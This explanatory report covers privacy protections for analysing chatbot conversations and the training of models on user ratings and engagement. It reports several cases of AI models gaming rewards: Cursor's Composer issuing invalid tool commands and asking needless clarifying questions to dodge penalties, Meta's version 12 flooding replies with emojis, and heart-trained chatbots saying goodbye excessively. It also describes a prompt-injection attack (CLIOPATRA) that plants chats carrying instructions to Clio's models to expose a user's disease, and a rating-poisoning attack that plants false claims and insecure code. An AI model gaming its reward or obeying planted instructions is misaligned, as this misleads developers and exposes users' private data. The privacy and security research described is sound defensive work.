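Suppose a neighbour thinks there is a 50% chance that the baker's chat is in the data. If δ is zero, the published result can raise that to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). A small ε leaves the neighbour almost as uncertain as before, since this limit is about 52% at ε = 0.1. It rises to about 73% at ε = 1 and 99% at ε = 5.

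The standard way to protect a count is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution. One chat can change a count by at most 1, so the noise needs a scale of 1/ε. The noise then has a probability density at z proportional to e^(−ε|z|), and moving z by 1 changes that density by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires.

At ε = 0.1 the scale is 10, so the noise averages 10 in size and stays below 30 about 95% of the time. If 1,000 people asked about buying out a partner, the published count would usually fall between 970 and 1,030, which is close enough for almost any purpose. If five people asked, the count would usually fall between −25 and 35 and would be negative about 30% of the time, so the analyst could not tell five people from none. This loss is unavoidable, because an analyst who could reliably tell five from four could also find out whether the baker was the fifth.

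A guarantee that covers each chat separately gives less protection to people with many chats. If ε = 0.1 for each chat, a person with 50 chats in the data has a combined epsilon of 50 × 0.1 = 5. The permitted factor becomes e^5, or about 148, which protects very little. To protect all 50 chats together at ε = 0.1, the company would need noise with a scale of 500, which would obscure even the count of 1,000. It could instead use only one chat from each person, but the sample would be smaller.

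Repeated releases add up in the same way. A company that publishes a new count from the same chats every week at ε = 0.1 will have used a total ε of 5.2 after a year. Users therefore learn little from an epsilon unless they also know whether it covers one chat or all of a person's chats, and how many releases it includes.

### Urania

Tamkin and colleagues considered using differential privacy in Clio but found it difficult to apply to rich written descriptions. Differential privacy relies on adding noise, which is easy to do with a number, but there is no obvious way to do it with a sentence. *URANIA*, a Google paper by Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), avoids this problem by keeping the chats away from the model that writes the final summary.

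Like Clio, Urania has a model describe each chat and turns the description into numbers. It finds cluster centres with a differentially private version of k-means, which limits how much any one chat can affect them. It then assigns each chat to its nearest centre, adds noise to each cluster's size, and skips clusters whose noisy size is too small.

A model then reads a sample of chats from each remaining cluster and picks up to five keywords for each chat from a fixed list of about 200. The baker's chat might contribute "business", "finance" and "food". Urania counts the keywords and adds noise to the counts. The noise has to be five times as large as for a single count, because one chat can affect up to five counts. Finally, a model writes a summary from only the most frequent keywords. It never receives the baker's message, so it can't repeat its details about Dev. The summary needs no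 noise of its own, because anything computed only from a differentially private result keeps the same guarantee.

Anthropic had not published Clio's code, so Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified copy of Clio. They ran both on a public collection of chats and measured how many of the copy's topics Urania also found. In the table, total epsilon is the sum of the settings for clustering, cluster sizes, keyword counts and choosing the list of keywords.

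| Setting in the paper | Total epsilon per chat | Topics found |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27% |
| High privacy | 5 | 8% |

Most of the loss comes from the noise, since the keyword method without noise still found 91% of the topics. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to about 300 at the strongest. Moving from the weakest setting to the next weakest, Urania lost only 11% of its summaries but 36% of the topics it had covered. The team suspects that the private clustering leaves out certain kinds of chats but couldn't determine which, though chats about rare topics are the obvious candidates.

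Other measures in the paper look much better. When a language model compared the two systems' summaries of the same chats, it preferred Urania's 62% to 70% of the time. But when a model scored the summaries separately from 1 to 5, both systems averaged less than 1.4, so the preference was between poor summaries. Urania's summaries also stayed close in meaning to the nearest summary from the Clio copy at every privacy setting, but this measure ignores the topics missing from Urania's summaries.

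The guarantee applies to each conversation separately, so it is weaker for people with several chats in the data. Even the paper's "high privacy" setting, an epsilon of 5, allows a single chat to change the probability of a result by a factor of up to 148. Someone with ten chats would have a combined epsilon of 50. Liu and colleagues leave protection for whole users to future work.

### Tests of how much leaks

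Two studies from 2026 planted secrets in chats and looked for them in the published summaries. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) created 3,000 artificial chats and inserted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and unusual phrases into many of them. Security researchers call these strings canaries. Software then grouped the chats into clusters and summarised each cluster by quoting examples from it.

Of the 52 clusters that contained canaries (planted strings), 50 (96.2%) leaked at least one, but only 2.8% of all the canaries leaked. The rates differ because a typical cluster held about 35 canaries and its summary quoted only a few chats. A company would care about the first rate because nearly every summary exposed somebody, while an individual user would care more about the second.

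Mehta then published only clusters with at least 25 chats, and had software delete anything that looked like an email address, phone number, postcode or canary. Nothing leaked, but the number of published clusters fell by 41%, from 54 to 32. The test was easier than real life because the software was set up to match the format of the planted strings. *CanaryBench* mainly shows that summaries should not quote users. It did not test Clio, whose models are instructed to describe chats in general terms instead of quoting them.

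*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested an attack on a local copy of Clio. The attacker plants chats that resemble the target's and contain instructions aimed at Clio's models. If the attack works, the planted chats are grouped in the same cluster as the target's, and the target's secret appears in the published summary. Kairouz, who works at Google, also co-wrote *URANIA*.

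The team mixed each of 100 artificial medical chats into 1,000 real chats from WildChat. The attacker knew the target user's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to find out which of 47 diseases the user had. A language model given the same facts without Clio's output guessed correctly 22% of the time. With the output, the attacker identified the disease for 39% of targets when Clio ran on Claude models, and for 81% when it ran on Alibaba's Qwen models.

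Some of those successes may have been lucky guesses. In a stricter version, the attacker's software named a disease only when it found one in a matching summary. Against Claude models, it named a disease for 17 of the 100 targets and was right every time. Against Qwen, it named one for 65 targets and was almost always right, which matches the "up to 65%" in the paper's abstract.

The attack became much less effective as the number of chats grew. With five known symptoms and Claude models, the stricter version extracted the disease from 26% of targets among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Every extracted disease was correct.

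Across four families of models, the attack extracted diseases from 163 clusters. Clio's auditor flagged none of them and gave more than half the top privacy score. Its stated reasons were that the summaries contained no names and that age and gender are common facts. But someone who already knows the target's age, gender and a symptom can recognise the right summary from those facts.

The researchers also attacked a version of Urania. Against Clio, every disease the software named in this comparison was correct. Against Urania at an epsilon of 25, with Claude models, only 48% were correct, because the noise sometimes put an unrelated disease into a summary. At an epsilon of 50, 65% were correct with Claude models and 100% with Qwen. The noise at an epsilon of 25 made the attack less accurate even though the formal guarantee was almost worthless, since it permits a factor of about 72 billion.

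### Layered filters or formal guarantees

When the researchers reported the attack, Anthropic acknowledged the general risk but questioned how feasible the attack was. Its August appendix gives the reasons. The company publishes a study's dates only afterwards, so an outsider doesn't know when to plant chats or what the study will be about. The planted chats must also be picked at random from a very large number of chats, form a cluster, and get past both automatic and human review. Anthropic considers this possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward.

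Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, may have learned the question and the dates in advance. They also point to reports that automated accounts already send chats to Claude in very large numbers, and argue that a privacy audit is most useful when it assumes a stronger attacker than seems practical today. The Imperial College team examined existing clusters, so it could not have planted any chats, and its result is not evidence against this attack.

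Random sampling is the strongest point in Anthropic's favor. An attacker can plant more chats but can't make Anthropic select the target's. Suppose a study samples one chat in every 1,000. Most of the tests used 49 planted chats, and to get that many into the sample, the attacker would have to plant about 49,000. The target's chat would still have a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection. Even if the attack succeeded 2% of the time after the target's chat was selected, it would work about once in 50,000 attempts. Knowing the dates and the question would not change those odds, although attacking many people at once might.

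For a study like the 2026 pilot, the risk to any one user therefore looks very small. But that estimate depends on the sampling rate, the models and the care of the reviewers, all of which can change without users knowing. A differential privacy guarantee doesn't depend on any of them, though a larger epsilon makes it weaker.

For counts over a fixed list of topics, the formal guarantee is usually worth having, since noise of about 30 hardly affects a count in the thousands. Written descriptions are harder to protect. Urania lost more than a quarter of the topics even at an epsilon of 17, where the guarantee is weak. Until better methods exist, a sensible compromise is to publish noisy counts, but to publish written descriptions only if they cover very large groups and people have checked them.

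### Analysis inside secure hardware

Filters and noise limit what the readers of a study can learn, but they don't stop a company from opening the chats it has stored. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system designed to keep the data from the company that runs the analysis. The system uses trusted execution environments, protected areas of a computer that encrypt their memory and can prove to another device which program they are running.

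Google uses the system for Recorder, an app on its Pixel phones that transcribes speech. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, explain that the system analyses some transcripts from users who have turned on the "Improve for everyone" setting. The phone encrypts the transcript and attaches a list of the processing steps it permits. A key service, which also runs in protected hardware, gives the decryption key only to programs on that list. Inside the protected hardware, a small language model assigns the transcript to a topic, such as a reminder or a business meeting. The software resets the model after each upload so that nothing carries over to the next. The system then counts the topics, adds noise, and releases only the noisy totals to Google.

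Outsiders can check much of this because Google publishes the code, and a public log records the approved programs and rules. The phone checks the log before it uploads anything, which prevents Google from secretly applying different rules to different users. Analysts can change the question they put to the model without changing the guarantee, because the noise still protects the totals. Even a question designed to single out one person would produce only noisy totals.

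The system's operator might still learn something from the length of the encrypted data, the time a program takes or its pattern of memory use. Cheu and colleagues have not yet closed these side channels, and they assume that the chip's manufacturer doesn't collude with the company running the analysis. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes a design that adds cryptographic protection to the hardware to reduce the trust users must place in any single party.

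The two accounts of the Recorder system also differ on what it protects. Lagzdin and Ramage give an epsilon of 1 per user, while Cheu and colleagues say the protected unit is a single upload. The two guarantees are equivalent only if each user contributes one upload to an analysis.

Recorder creates its transcripts on the user's phone, so Google can analyse them without holding a readable copy. An ordinary chatbot company already has a copy of the baker's message on its servers, and running the analysis in secure hardware would not protect that copy.

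## Ratings and reactions as a training signal

A company that stores its users' chats can also train its models on how those users reacted. A reward model trained on paid annotators' judgments learns the researchers' idea of a good reply, because the annotators follow guidelines that the researchers wrote. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, argues that ordinary users have more varied goals and values than annotators, and that a chatbot for millions of people should learn from those people directly.

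User feedback is also cheap, because the people who give it are already using the product. It is plentiful as well. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that one model in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, handles over 400 million requests a day. User feedback is also more current than annotation. When a tax rule changes, users can start correcting outdated answers the same day, while an annotation project may need weeks to cover the change.

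### What a thumbs-up measures

These advantages matter only if users' reactions are a good guide to the quality of the replies. Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to read his girlfriend's private messages. The chatbot refuses, as it should, and he presses thumbs-down. Training that treats his rating as a measure of quality will make such refusals rarer.

Users can't mark a reply down for a mistake they don't know about. For example, a woman might ask a chatbot whether the government insures the investment account she has just opened. If the chatbot wrongly says it does, she may give the reply a thumbs-up out of relief. If she finds out a year later, she is unlikely to go back and change the rating.

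Suppose a student spends an hour revising for an exam with a chatbot, then says he is going to bed. The chatbot wishes him luck, and he reacts to that message with a heart. He may be grateful for the whole hour, but the heart is recorded as a reaction to the final message.

All of these people rated honestly, but their ratings reflected only how the replies looked at the time. That is close to what the developer wants to know about a birthday poem, whereas a rating of an answer about insurance mostly shows whether the user was pleased to hear it. This weakness probably contributed to the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

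### Meta's heart reactions

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart, and they do so for about 0.1% of replies. Han and colleagues chose hearts over thumbs-up and thumbs-down as their signal because hearts have a clear meaning, are common enough, and had the strongest link to retention. When the share of a new user's first-day replies with hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The hearts may have nothing to do with why people came back, since people who already like a chatbot probably give more hearts and return more often. Han and colleagues' method could also use other behaviour, such as whether someone returns the next day.

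The team then trained a classifier, P[Love], to estimate the probability that a reply will get a heart. They trained it on a million replies, each with up to ten earlier turns of the chat. Because hearts are rare, the team raised their share of this data from 0.1% to 10%. The scores therefore overstate the real chance of a heart, but they can still be used to rank replies. Given one reply with a heart and one without, the classifier scores the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time.

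Each heart applies to a single reply rather than to a comparison between two. To test how much this matters, the team deleted one reply from each pair in a public dataset of comparisons and trained a reward model on the remaining replies. Its accuracy at picking the better reply was only about 3% lower than that of a model trained on full pairs.

The classifier also predicted how users would react to new models. The team had ten versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts, then compared each version's average score with the change in hearts when it ran in an A/B test. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. But ten versions is a small sample, and Meta had not trained any of them to earn hearts. The score may no longer predict hearts well once a model has learned to raise it.

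To test this, the team next trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 using separate reward models for helpfulness, safety and hearts. The first two were based on annotators' judgements. During training, the chatbot wrote four replies to each prompt, a reward model picked the best, and the algorithm made that reply more likely, with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. Helpfulness always had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. Hearts had a weight of 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive version. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

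| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart rate | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Hearts per million replies | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

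The live results were consistent with the classifier's predictions. The classifier's average score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, and both figures lie within the margins of error for the rise in hearts, roughly 1% to 19% and 19% to 37%. These wide margins should probably be wider still, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one user can send many. Even the aggressive version received only about 280 extra hearts per million replies.

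The helpfulness score fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. The gaps between the Bradley-Terry scores are easier to interpret than the percentages. The aggressive version's gap of 0.25 implies that an annotator would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time. The moderate version's gap of 0.07 implies about 52%, so it lost very little helpfulness. Safety violations rose by about the same amount in both versions, which suggests that even a small weight on hearts increases them. Both versions also refused slightly fewer harmless requests.

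In return, users mostly got a change in tone. The replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

Meta's classifier gave some valid refusals low scores, because users seldom react warmly to a refusal. Filtering out such examples helped only a little, so the team left them in and relied on the safety reward model to counteract them. The classifier was also poor at telling true replies from false ones. Replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart.

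Users tend to give hearts at the end of a good chat, and training amplified this link, so the model learned to end chats. The aggressive version overused phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" and repeatedly said goodbye when a user typed gibberish. One reply to a greeting said how nice the chat had been and wished the user a wonderful day. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

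Han and colleagues suggest rewarding a high heart score only when the helpfulness score is also high. This would reward a goodbye when the user is leaving but not in reply to "hello". It might stop the misplaced goodbyes, but it would not filter out the false answer about insurance unless the helpfulness model could detect the error.

### Complaints and corrections in the next message

Many people who are unhappy with a reply never press a rating button. They write "no, in euros" or ask again in different words. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied such implicit feedback in WildChat and in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chats from a website where people compare chatbots. They counted four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, explaining how to correct an error, and asking for something the reply left out.

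The researchers labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. More than half of the messages in the later turns contained feedback, and little of it was positive. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, detected only 36% of the feedback the researchers had marked, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback.

Praise was a poor guide to good behaviour. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and the team found that some users praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused. Refusals explain little of the negative feedback, since they made up less than 3% of replies.

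To test whether complaints could improve a model, the team had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to users' requests, with or without seeing the complaint that followed the original reply. They then trained two older, weaker models on 20,000 conversations at a time. The table shows the results for one of them, Vicuna-7B, trained on WildChat data. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short test questions, while WildBench has longer, harder requests from real users.

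| Training data | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Original replies, labelled as praised or criticised | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| New answers to randomly chosen requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to requests that had led to complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| New answers that took the complaint into account | 6.86 | 23.4 |

For Vicuna, using the content of the complaints gave the best result on MT-Bench and the worst on WildBench. Mistral-7B also did best on MT-Bench with this data, but it did much worse on WildBench than when it learned from answers written without the complaints. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows the requests less closely. Labelling replies as praised or criticised, which takes the least work, made almost no difference to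 Vicuna's MT-Bench score and slightly lowered its WildBench score.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, got better results by using follow-up messages to train a reward model, but they found much less usable feedback than Liu and colleagues had. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, 82% expressed no judgement of the previous reply, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. The two studies probably differ because Liu and colleagues counted a rephrased question as negative feedback, while Peng and colleagues required explicit evidence and treated anything unclear as neutral.

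A language model sorted the messages into rejection, correction, unclear, positive engagement and satisfaction. Praise was rare, so the team looked for more of it among the unclear messages. They counted an unclear message as positive if the user had praised the chatbot within two turns while discussing the same subject, which added about 12,300 examples. They discarded the other unclear messages, leaving about 186,000 replies labeled from 1 (rejection) to 4 (satisfaction).

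The reward model estimates the probability that a reply's label is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and combines them:

score = 1 + P(above 1) + P(above 2) + P(above 3)

If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6, which is the average label under the model's predictions. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, this score can be interpreted on its own, so a developer can compare replies to different prompts or reject every reply that scores below 2.

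The team compared its 8-billion-parameter reward model with eight conventional ones, some of them much larger. It came first on two of seven measures. Its clearest win was on a test in which the worse reply has the more attractive style. It chose the better reply 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best conventional model. Meta's classifier, by contrast, mainly picked up tone. The difference is probably due to the feedback, since a heart shows that someone was pleased, while a comment like "the second date is wrong" identifies an error.

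Peng and colleagues also used the reward model to train a small Llama chatbot. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 83.6% to 87.9%, and its score on Arena-Hard, a test in which another model grades replies to difficult requests, rose from 55.7 to 63.5. A conventional reward model raised the scores to 86.7% and 57.7. These gains depended on scoring fresh replies throughout training. When the team scored a fixed set of replies in advance, the chatbot's average across six tests hardly improved.

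This data also contained angry reactions to correct refusals. A language model checked the negative labels and found about 572 cases in which the chatbot had been right to refuse. Correcting them changed only 0.3% of the data, but it raised a smaller reward model's accuracy at preferring proper refusals from 28.5% to 90.4%. Its accuracy at preferring helpful answers to harmless requests fell from 97.0% to 72.0%, so the correction replaced a bias against refusing with a milder one in favour of it. Meta's filter may have achieved less because 99.9% of other replies also got no heart, so a refusal without one has no mistaken label to correct.

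### Who supplies the feedback

Chats that get feedback are an unrepresentative sample of all chats. Meta found that hearts cluster in companionship, recommendations and personal writing. Suppose that 10% of replies are in companionship chats, and that 0.55% of those get a heart, compared with 0.05% of all other replies. The overall rate is then 0.1%, as at Meta, but 55% of the hearts come from companionship chats. A chatbot trained on these hearts will learn a manner that suits companionship and also use it with people asking about tax. The developer can correct for this by giving each kind of chat its proper weight, but can't correct for people who never rate anything, because their preferences are missing from the data.

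The number of people giving ratings matters, as well as the number of ratings. Peng and colleagues trained reward models on pairs of equally sized datasets, one with data from ten times as many users as the other. The data from more users consistently produced the better model. Limiting how much feedback each account contributes should therefore help, even if it means discarding some feedback.

Such a limit would also make deliberate poisoning harder. In this attack, a tiny group supplies most of the feedback on one subject, rating replies dishonestly to plant a behaviour in the next version of the model. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, simulated an attacker with an ordinary account who could only write prompts and rate the replies. In one experiment, the attacker promoted false financial news. A small open model chose the false claim in 34% of multiple-choice questions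 before training on the poisoned ratings and in about 81% afterwards.

The number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share of the total, so even millions of honest users may not offset one dishonest one. When the team mixed 100 poisoned ratings with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false claim 73% of the time. The ordinary ratings concerned other subjects, so they did little to counteract the attack.

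The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were poisoned, false claims appeared in only 16% of its answers. Insecure programming habits were easier to plant, probably because the model had already learned them. After the attack, 60% of its answers to coding requests contained the security flaw. Its scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who checked only those would miss the attack. Direct preference optimisation was less vulnerable than the team's main training method. Hillel and colleagues used models with 7 billion parameters, and a commercial developer may filter ratings in ways that outsiders can't see.

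### Accepted edits in coding assistants

Programmers give feedback on a coding assistant as they work, by accepting, rewriting or ignoring the changes it suggests. They don't have to press a rating button, so the signal covers nearly every user. Faulty code also often fails soon after they accept it, which provides further feedback.

Cursor's Tab model suggests the next edit as the user types. Jackson and colleagues explain its reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

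0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so the model learns to show nothing when p is lower. The version trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. They therefore accepted almost exactly as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with fewer interruptions.

In 2026, Cursor described a similar method for Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a simulation can imitate a programmer's computer much better than it can imitate the programmer. Cursor therefore releases a version, collects users' reactions, adjusts the model, tests it and releases the next version, as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, the rate at which edits stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages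 fell by 3.13%.

Composer also learned to exploit the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model gave an invalid command to a tool, such as the one that reads files. The model learned to give an invalid command when it was likely to fail a task, to avoid the penalty. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward in both cases. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed in live use, because people trying to get work done are unforgiving. Their argument is convincing for an edit that breaks the program, but less so for a security flaw like the one in the poisoning study, because the program still runs.

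Users may also accept a suggestion and later change or delete it. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a model for Tencent's coding assistant, CodeBuddy, on the code that users ended up keeping. At each request for a suggestion, the software records the text before and after the cursor. When the user moves on, it treats the code now between those two passages as the right answer. A language model then trims this code to the length of a useful suggestion, and filters remove passwords and faulty code.

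As the team refined the process over five months, the acceptance rate among Tencent Cloud's own developers rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. These figures compare successive months, so other changes may have contributed. Among external users, the rate was 37.6%, compared with 25.0% for the earlier model, which suggests that the model had learned more than the habits of Tencent's developers. Dong and colleagues warn that the code a user keeps may be a quick workaround, and that a model trained on it would learn to suggest more workarounds.

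GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is collecting more of this data for its Copilot assistant. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from 24 April it would train on prompts, outputs and code from users on individual plans unless they opted out. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* lists accepted and modified suggestions and thumbs-up ratings among the data covered. According to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*, using data from Microsoft employees had already raised acceptance rates for Copilot's suggestions in tests.

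*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a model whose reward comes from a language model that grades each inline suggestion. Users' reactions instead help GitHub decide which trained version to release. Its A/B tests measure how many suggestions people accept, dismiss and ignore, and how much accepted text is still there after 30 seconds and after five minutes. Because these reactions aren't part of the reward, the model doesn't learn directly which tricks win acceptance. But a company that tests many versions and releases the one with the best figures is still selecting for those figures. GitHub tested nearly thirty candidates in the summer of 2025 without finding one good enough to release.

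Users also disagree about what a helpful assistant does. Some developers told GitHub that Copilot made suggestions too eagerly, while others wanted more suggestions, sooner, so a model trained towards one acceptance rate for everyone will annoy both groups to some extent. Such measures also depend on the editor as well as the model. In one Copilot experiment, the team left the model unchanged but stopped the editor from showing ignored suggestions again, which reduced dismissals by 22.4%. Introducing a new unified model, along with changes to the editor, reduced them by only 10.1%, and this result was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

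## Engagement as a goal for a chatbot

The maker of a coding assistant can check whether a suggestion is still in the program five minutes later. Developers of general chatbots have no similar check for a chat about algebra or a bad day, so they often measure engagement instead.

Engagement measures how people use the chatbot. Satisfaction is how pleased they are at the time, and ratings capture part of it. Approval on reflection is what they think of it later, once they know how things turned out. Benefit is whether the chatbot left them better off than they would have been without it, and people can be wrong about that even on reflection.

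Suppose a 15-year-old called Amina uses a chatbot as an algebra tutor. It makes her try each step before it helps, which annoys her, so she rarely presses thumbs-up. By March she can solve the problems alone, so she stops using the app. She passes her exam and is grateful to the chatbot, but in the company's retention figures she looks the same as a pupil who gave up.

Suppose a man whose marriage has ended talks to a companion chatbot, one that plays a friend or partner, until three every morning. Measured by engagement, he is one of the product's great successes. He also enjoys most of the chats and rates them well. But he has stopped seeing his brother, keeps arriving late for work, has twice deleted the app and reinstalled it, and wishes he had never started.

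Neither case is typical. Someone who gets good help with a tax form is usually pleased both then and later, saves some money and comes back next year. Problems arise when a company makes usage the goal, because serving users less well can increase usage. Amina might have stayed longer with a tutor that simply gave her the answers, and the man would have spent less time with a companion that told him to go to bed at midnight.

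### How Meta optimised its AI characters

Meta has published an unusually detailed account of how it optimised a chatbot for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta developed seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and released eight more by April 2025, following roughly the same process for each.

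The cycle begins with a sample of live chats. Software removes chats that fail privacy and safety checks, then drops near-duplicates. The team adjusts the rest so that at least 10% of the samples are opening exchanges and no single character supplies more than 3%.

Annotators then read a character's description, the chat so far and two replies, and choose the more engaging one. They also flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor replies. The team filters out pairs that differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model doesn't simply learn to give higher scores to replies that are longer or have more emojis.

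The team trains a Bradley-Terry reward model on the annotators' choices and treats it as its main guide. It also trains models on interaction logs to predict what the user will do next. One, p(continue), estimates the probability that the user will continue the chat within ten minutes, and another, p(thumb up), the probability of a thumbs-up. The team also tried to predict heart reactions, thumbs-down and written feedback, but found p(continue) and p(thumb up) the most reliable.

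Next, the team uses these models to select replies. For each sampled chat, a language model writes several candidates, the scoring models rank them, and the best one becomes a training example if its score is high enough. Researchers call this rejection sampling. The chatbot then learns to imitate the selected replies, so predictions about users' behaviour affect its training only through the choice of examples.

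In the reinforcement learning stage, the chatbot writes new replies to unfinished chats, and a reward model trained on annotators' judgments scores them. To find difficult chats, the team first picked those with low average scores, but this gave role-play and romantic chats four times their normal share because the reward model scores long chats lower. The team then switched to chats whose candidate replies differed most in score.

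Nie and colleagues kept p(continue) and p(thumb up) out of this stage because a chatbot could exploit them too easily. Users seldom give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but often give one to the final answer, so the chatbot would learn to write long answers instead of asking what the user meant. Users also tend to react at the end of a chat, which is why Meta's model trained on heart reactions learned to say goodbye too often. Positive reactions are also much more common in some kinds of chat than in others, so a model can predict them by recognising, for example, a romantic role-play, without evaluating the reply.

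Finally, the team compares the new version with the current one in a seven-day A/B test, usually giving each version 10% of the traffic.

### Breadth and depth

The tests have two main measures. Engagement breadth is the average share of the test period in which people were active. Suppose a test has n users and D periods, such as days. Let Y(i,d) be 1 if user i was active in period d and 0 if not. Then

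breadth = (1/n) × Σᵢ [(1/D) × Σ_d Y(i,d)]

Engagement depth is the average amount of use among people who used the product at all. Let S(i) be user i's total use over the week, in messages or minutes for example, and let A(i) be 1 if S(i) is above zero and 0 if not. Then

depth = Σᵢ S(i) / Σᵢ A(i)

Suppose a chatbot has four users over seven days. One chats every day and sends 70 messages, one chats on two days and sends 10, and two never open the app. Breadth, the average share of days on which users chat, is (1 + 2/7 + 0 + 0) / 4, or about 32%. Depth is 80 / 2, or 40 messages per active user. If the person who sent 10 messages stops chatting, breadth falls to 25% but depth rises to 70. Depth can therefore improve because casual users have left, so developers need to read it alongside breadth.

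Meta reports each result as a percentage change from the version already in use. Seven of the eight versions released after the launch raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. If people had been active two days a week on average, an 8.8% gain would raise that to about 2.2 days. The table shows two of the successes and the one failure.

| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
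|---|---|---|
| 11 | +4.47% | +18.2% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% |

Some of the gains came from new features. Letting users ask a character for images raised breadth by 1.7%. The next version, which let characters send images unprompted and included other improvements, raised it by another 2.1%. Training on chats with the latest version, rather than with older ones, raised depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%.

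Version 12 was a case of reward hacking. It had looked like the best version yet because, on users' chats, the reward model preferred its replies to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On internal testers' chats, the rate was only 43.7%, and the new version used far too many emojis. The team now aims for a preference rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning.

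The A/B test detected the problem with version 12 because the test measured engagement. A version that raised engagement but harmed its users would have passed the same test.

### What Meta measured about welfare

Meta checked more than engagement. Safety classifiers screened chats and characters, and each new version had to pass automated safety checks and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful replies. Over the 15 versions, needless refusals in users' chats fell from over 20% to under 5%, and the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%. The team also tested general ability, and version 7 scored 50.5% on a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 68.0% for the standard Llama model of the same size.

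All of these figures describe the chatbot. Nie and colleagues present the product as serving entertainment, social connection and well-being, but they report no measure of users' loneliness, sleep, time with other people or wish to use the chatbot less. Seven days is also too short to detect a dependence that takes a month to develop.

An average doesn't show which users account for the extra use. If 100 active users send 50 messages each in a week, an 18.2% gain in depth means 910 more messages. Everyone may have sent about nine more, or five people may have sent 182 more each. The second is much more worrying, but depth is the same in both cases.

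### Training on engagement and choosing by A/B test

A company can train a model on engagement, so that each predicted user reaction adjusts its parameters. Or it can train several versions on something else and release the one that gets the most engagement in an A/B test. Choosing between finished models gives the company much less information about what users respond to.

Information theory measures how much a choice conveys in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking the best of eight versions is like answering three such questions, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, so it conveys at most 3 bits, and less if one version was the favourite from the start. That is far too little information to teach a chatbot which phrases keep a lonely man typing. A choice between two replies conveys up to one bit, so 100,000 such comparisons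 can give a reward model up to 100,000 bits.

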